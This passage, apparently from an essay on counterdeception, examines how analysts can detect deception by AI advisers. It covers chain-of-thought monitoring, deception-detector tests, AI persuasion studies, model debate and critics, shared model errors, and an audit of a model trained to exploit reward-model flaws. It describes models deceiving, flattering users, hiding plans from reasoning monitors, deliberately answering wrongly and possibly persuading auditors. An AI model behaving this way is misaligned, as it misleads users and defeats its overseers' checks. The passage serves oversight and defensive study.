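The same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, so the reasoning is not independent evidence in the way that an aerial photograph is. It is more like an agent's private diary, which is valuable while he thinks nobody reads it and may still contain slips once he suspects someone does, but he chooses what to write. Smith and colleagues consider written reasoning a sound but incomplete source of evidence about current models. It does not always reflect what produced the answer, and a more capable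 model might plan without writing its plans down. AI developers reported in 2026 that the reasoning of some newer models was becoming harder to monitor.

Reasoning that states a plan to mislead is strong evidence of deception, since an honest model would hardly ever write it. Innocent reasoning is weaker evidence of honesty, and its strength depends on how often deceptive answers come with revealing reasoning. Suppose that the probability of deception is 5% and that honest answers never come with such reasoning. If 60% of deceptive answers do, innocent reasoning lowers the probability of deception to 2%. If only 10% do, the probability falls to 4.5%, which hardly justifies reading the reasoning. Nobody can measure that percentage in real use without another way to identify the deceptions that the reasoning hides.

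### Deception in a test and deception in use

Nearly all these figures come from lies that researchers arranged by telling the model to lie, giving it a role in which lying made sense, or training it to lie. Smith and colleagues doubt that such cases show how well a detector would work against a model with aims of its own. In one test, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents, and the president questions the agent about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its ramrod posture and unflinching gaze, as though it were writing fiction. A detector that found no intent to deceive in that answer might have been right, but the test would count it as a miss.

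They describe another case in which someone says he will build a biological weapon if the model answers a question correctly, and allows it to reply only with a letter. Google's Gemma model gave the wrong letter, then explained that it had done so deliberately to disrupt his plan. A model that discloses its lie is probably trying to refuse within the rules of the question. There is a similar doubt about whether models that researchers have trained to lie are really lying. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of these models and found little evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Those models may only have learned to produce false sentences when prompted.

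These problems could make a detector look worse than it is, if the models it was tested on were not really lying, or better than it is, if it recognised the style of the test. The results are still a reason to withhold trust, because a detector's failure on lies arranged for a test provides no evidence that it would succeed on other lies.

The tests also concentrate on false statements, which are not the kind of deception an analyst most needs to detect. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 tests and found that all of them covered false statements, nine covered the omission of important facts, and only three touched on statements that are true but misleading. An AI source that supports a false belief by selecting true reports would pass most of these tests.

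An organisation can collect some evidence from its own use of a model by checking the model's claims to have read a document or run a search against a log that other software keeps. It can count the false claims and see whether they become more common when the truth would disappoint the user, without a theory about the model's beliefs. These logs cannot be used to check the model's judgments about what an enemy intends.

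## Setting critics, auditors and rival models against an AI source

When logs can't be used to check a model's judgment, people can still argue against it. A critic has some advantages in challenging an AI adviser that he would not have with a colleague, because the model has no reputation to protect and no say in his promotion.

Two signs that help people judge a dispute between experts are much less useful when one of the experts is an AI model. A human analyst who has to answer an objection in writing may reveal that his case is weak, but a model can write a fluent reply to anything in seconds. When a human expert gives way, the critic probably had a point, but a sycophantic model may abandon a correct answer just because someone disagreed. The people who rely on the advice therefore have to judge the argument themselves. They can have a person or another model argue against the AI source,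 or have outsiders examine how it works.

### Human critics

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. In three of its four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

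The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about an unrelated subject, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by 21 pence.

Coaching did little to close the gap. Forty-three of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when Hackenburg and colleagues slowed it to human speed and cut its messages from nearly 300 words to about 55. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

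The total number of claims made by each group of humans or AI systems predicted the group's persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false, so a critic who spots a false claim can't assume that anyone else has noticed it.

An agency could limit the number of claims an AI adviser may make. Suppose one of the model's claims is false and a critic has time to check five, chosen at random. He will find the false one 14% of the time if there are 37 claims, and 42% of the time if there are 12. If the model has to list the five claims on which its conclusion depends, with a source for each, he can check them all.

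The experiments do not show that a human critic would lose a debate against an AI adviser, because each participant heard only one side and the human and AI persuaders never debated each other. The questions were about policy, so neither side could argue for a provably correct answer. The persuaders were also strangers to the participants, while an analyst may know and trust the critic. Knowledge of the subject gave only a little protection. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed people and 7.0 among less-informed ones.

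In an expectation-confirming deception, the AI adviser hardly needs to persuade its users, because they already believe what it tells them. The critic has to change their minds, which is a reason to consider using an AI as the critic. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to different groups of humans. But a persuasive critic can also talk people out of true beliefs, so an experiment on AI critics needs a question with a right answer.

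### Language models as devil's advocates

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) used a task of this kind, in which 138 groups of three each had to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Everyone knew the same four facts about each candidate, and each member also knew two facts that the others did not. Each member's information favoured a different candidate, so the group had to combine what its members knew to find the right one. Israel had a similar problem in September 2023, when the review department understood why Hamas might attack and Unit 8200 knew how it might do so.

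GPT-5, a language model, followed the discussion in two thirds of the groups. It could summarise what people had said, prompt a quiet member, or play devil's advocate when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. It did not have the facts about the candidates. Of the 46 groups without the model, 15 (33%) chose correctly, compared with 52 of the 92 groups with it (57%).

The devil's advocate may have contributed little to the improvement, since most groups also received summaries and some received prompts. The result is also hard to interpret because a group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and groups with the model were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from persuading a last dissenter to join a majority that was already right, whereas a devil's advocate is meant to challenge the majority. Córdova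 and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which a language model led groups to share more information but did not reliably make them more accurate.

The members of each group did not all start with the same wrong favourite, whereas after a successful deception they would. When members disagree at the start, a model can help just by getting them to explain why. If everyone has read the same planted reports, no member can add a fact the others lack, and a critic who knows nothing about the subject can only ask what would change their minds.

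Having a committee review an AI's advice is not enough protection. Before their devil's advocate experiment, Chiang and colleagues found that groups follow an AI's recommendations more readily than individuals do, even when the recommendations are wrong. An AI critic may work better if it asks questions instead of arguing a case. Lee and colleagues designed theirs this way because earlier research suggested that questions make people think more critically. A question such as "Who sent these five reports?" also gives people no new claims to check.

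### Debate between models

In a debate, two models argue for different answers, or one proposes an answer and another criticises it, before a judge who may know less than either. Researchers hope this will let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, because exposing a lie should be easier than defending one. They often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for one answer, much as an AI adviser does.

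*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) gives some support to this hope. Models were most persuasive when they defended what they believed, although arguing against their beliefs sometimes led them to produce more elaborate and better arguments. But a model's beliefs depend on its evidence. If the enemy's reports have convinced both debaters that the attack is coming at A, the one defending A will have this advantage, and the one arguing for B will be like an assigned devil's advocate.

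The latest results are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares judges' answers before and after a debate, which separates what they learned from what they already knew. Human judges improved. Consultancy did not help, with accuracy at 51% before it and 49% after. Results varied when language models judged debates. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%. The rise was barely statistically significant and the fall narrowly missed significance, so chance could explain either. Both models were usually right before the debate, which left them little room to improve.

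*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers an explanation for such differences. It tested debate on coding and logic problems whose answers a program could check. Debate worked better than consultancy when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust. In two pairings of models, the critic was no better than the judge, and debate had no effect. The judges in those pairings also checked much less once a critic joined.

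A single independent critique provided most of the benefit, and rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. This suits an agency because one short critique takes less work than a debate and gives a fluent model less chance to persuade the judge through the number of its claims. A judge can't run a program to find out what an enemy intends, but he can check whether a report exists, whether it supports the model's claims, and whether two reports came from the same agent. Critiques should therefore concentrate on claims that can be checked in these ways.

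An earlier experiment shows what can happen when a model is given only a false case. Heitkoetter, Gerovitch and Newhouse (2024), in *An Assessment of Model-on-Model Deception*, had four models write more than 10,000 misleading explanations about exam answers, then asked the models to judge those answers. GPT-3.5 was right nearly 70% of the time without an explanation and 20% of the time with one. Guessing would have scored 50%. The more capable models were misled only slightly less often, but all four are now several generations old. The test included no honest explanations, so it could not measure how often the models would wrongly reject one.

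### Giving models the analysts' procedures

A model can also use analytic procedures on its own work. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 988 cases from science, finance, computer failures and accidents. They rewrote reports by human experts to remove the conclusions, then asked the models to suggest hypotheses worth investigating. Each model worked once without help and once with a library of 12 procedures, many of them from a handbook that Heuer co-wrote. These included ACH, devil's advocacy and the "premortem", in which an analyst assumes that the leading hypothesis is wrong and works out how the mistake happened.

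Another model compared the answers in pairs, and Zhong and colleagues turned the results into ratings, much as chess federations rate players. The model's ranking closely matched that of human experts. The procedures raised one model's rating by 88 points and lowered another's by nearly 60. Averaged over all the models, the effect was almost exactly zero, but this hides a difference between two kinds of case:

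| Kind of case | What the models had to submit | Models that improved | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific research | One hypothesis | 3 of 15 | −25 |
| Finance, computer failures and accidents | As many hypotheses as they wished | 11 of 15 | +25 |

The second kind is closer to intelligence work, and its average gain is still 16 points without the model that improved most. These averages are rough, since the cases differed in subject and in the number of hypotheses allowed. Zhong and colleagues saw in several models' records that the model had produced several plausible explanations while using the procedures but left most of them out of its final answer, which is one likely reason for the losses. In the example of A and B, a model might generate the hypothesis of a feint at A and then drop it, so an analyst should ask to see every hypothesis the model generated.

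The benchmark did not measure the effect of ACH alone, because the models chose which procedures to use. It rated how well-founded and useful their hypotheses were, but not whether they were true, and it included no planted evidence. A model that gave good support for the hypothesis that a move was a feint would score well even if the move was real.

### When the critic makes the same mistakes

Agreement between an adviser and a critic is reassuring only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose that two models each answer 80% of questions correctly, and that every question has two possible answers:

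| When the adviser is wrong, the critic is also wrong | How often they agree | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time (independent errors) | 68% | 94% |
| 60% of the time | 84% | 86% |
| Always (identical errors) | 100% | 80% |

Agreement between the models cuts the chance of a mistake from 20% to 6% when their errors are independent. Models with identical errors will always agree, which makes them look more dependable, but their agreement gives the analyst no further information.

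Language models share many errors. In 2025 Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Buying the critic from a rival company therefore helps less than it seems to, particularly if the agency buys the best model from each.

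Ordinary test questions probably understate how often models will make the same mistake in counterdeception. Those questions contain no planted evidence, so shared mistakes come from the models' training. Planted reports add another shared cause of error, so even two models with quite different training will agree more often than their record on other questions would suggest.

A critic is more useful when it has evidence from an independent channel. One model could receive only the agents' reports and another only the aerial photographs, with neither seeing the other's conclusion. Agreement between them would then be stronger evidence, and if they disagreed, the analyst would know which sources to check.

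### Outside teams that examine the model

Unlike a critic, who disputes what a model says, an auditor investigates why the model says it. In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams look for it without knowing what it was. The model tried to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. It had learned, for example, that they gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so it added chocolate to dishes where it did not belong.

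Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, looked for revealing patterns in the internal states, and used prompts designed to expose the objective. The fourth team could only question the model, and did not find the objective. An agency that rents a model over the internet has the same limited access as the fourth team.

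Three successes and one failure are too few to show how much each kind of access helps. The training data also included invented documents that described the flaws in the reward models, so the teams with access could find something close to a written account of the model's behavior. There might be no such account of an objective that arose by accident. Later in 2025, Anthropic gave AI agents the same task. A single agent found the objective in about 13% of its investigations, and a system that combined findings from many investigations did so about 42% of the time.

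The model in the original exercise had a hidden objective, so the exercise could not show how often auditors would wrongly report one in an honest model. A large model produces so much text and has so many internal patterns that a determined team could probably compile a list of suspicious signs as long as Bagley's in the Nosenko case. A fairer exercise would give each team several models, only some with hidden objectives, and count false accusations as well as discoveries.

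Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI with aims of its own might use persuasion on its auditors. Auditors can reduce this risk by deciding beforehand which results would count against the model, and by having one person question it and another, who has not read its explanations, score the answers.

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. These evaluators could have the access that the fourth team lacked. How much protection they provide will depend on whether they can examine training data as well as finished models, choose what to investigate, and publish findings the company dislikes. The pledges alone do not settle these questions, and a permanent place inside an organisation does not guarantee influence over it, as the case of Israel's review department shows.

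Even a perfect audit of the model would miss lies that come from the documents it reads. A red team playing the enemy could test for this weakness by adding five false reports to a file of old ones on a case whose outcome is known. The false reports would fit what the analysts expected at the time and share signs of a single source. The team would then check whether the model, or a critic set against it, notices the common origin. A second file, with five honest reports from one real network, would show how often the model or critic raises the same suspicion about them.
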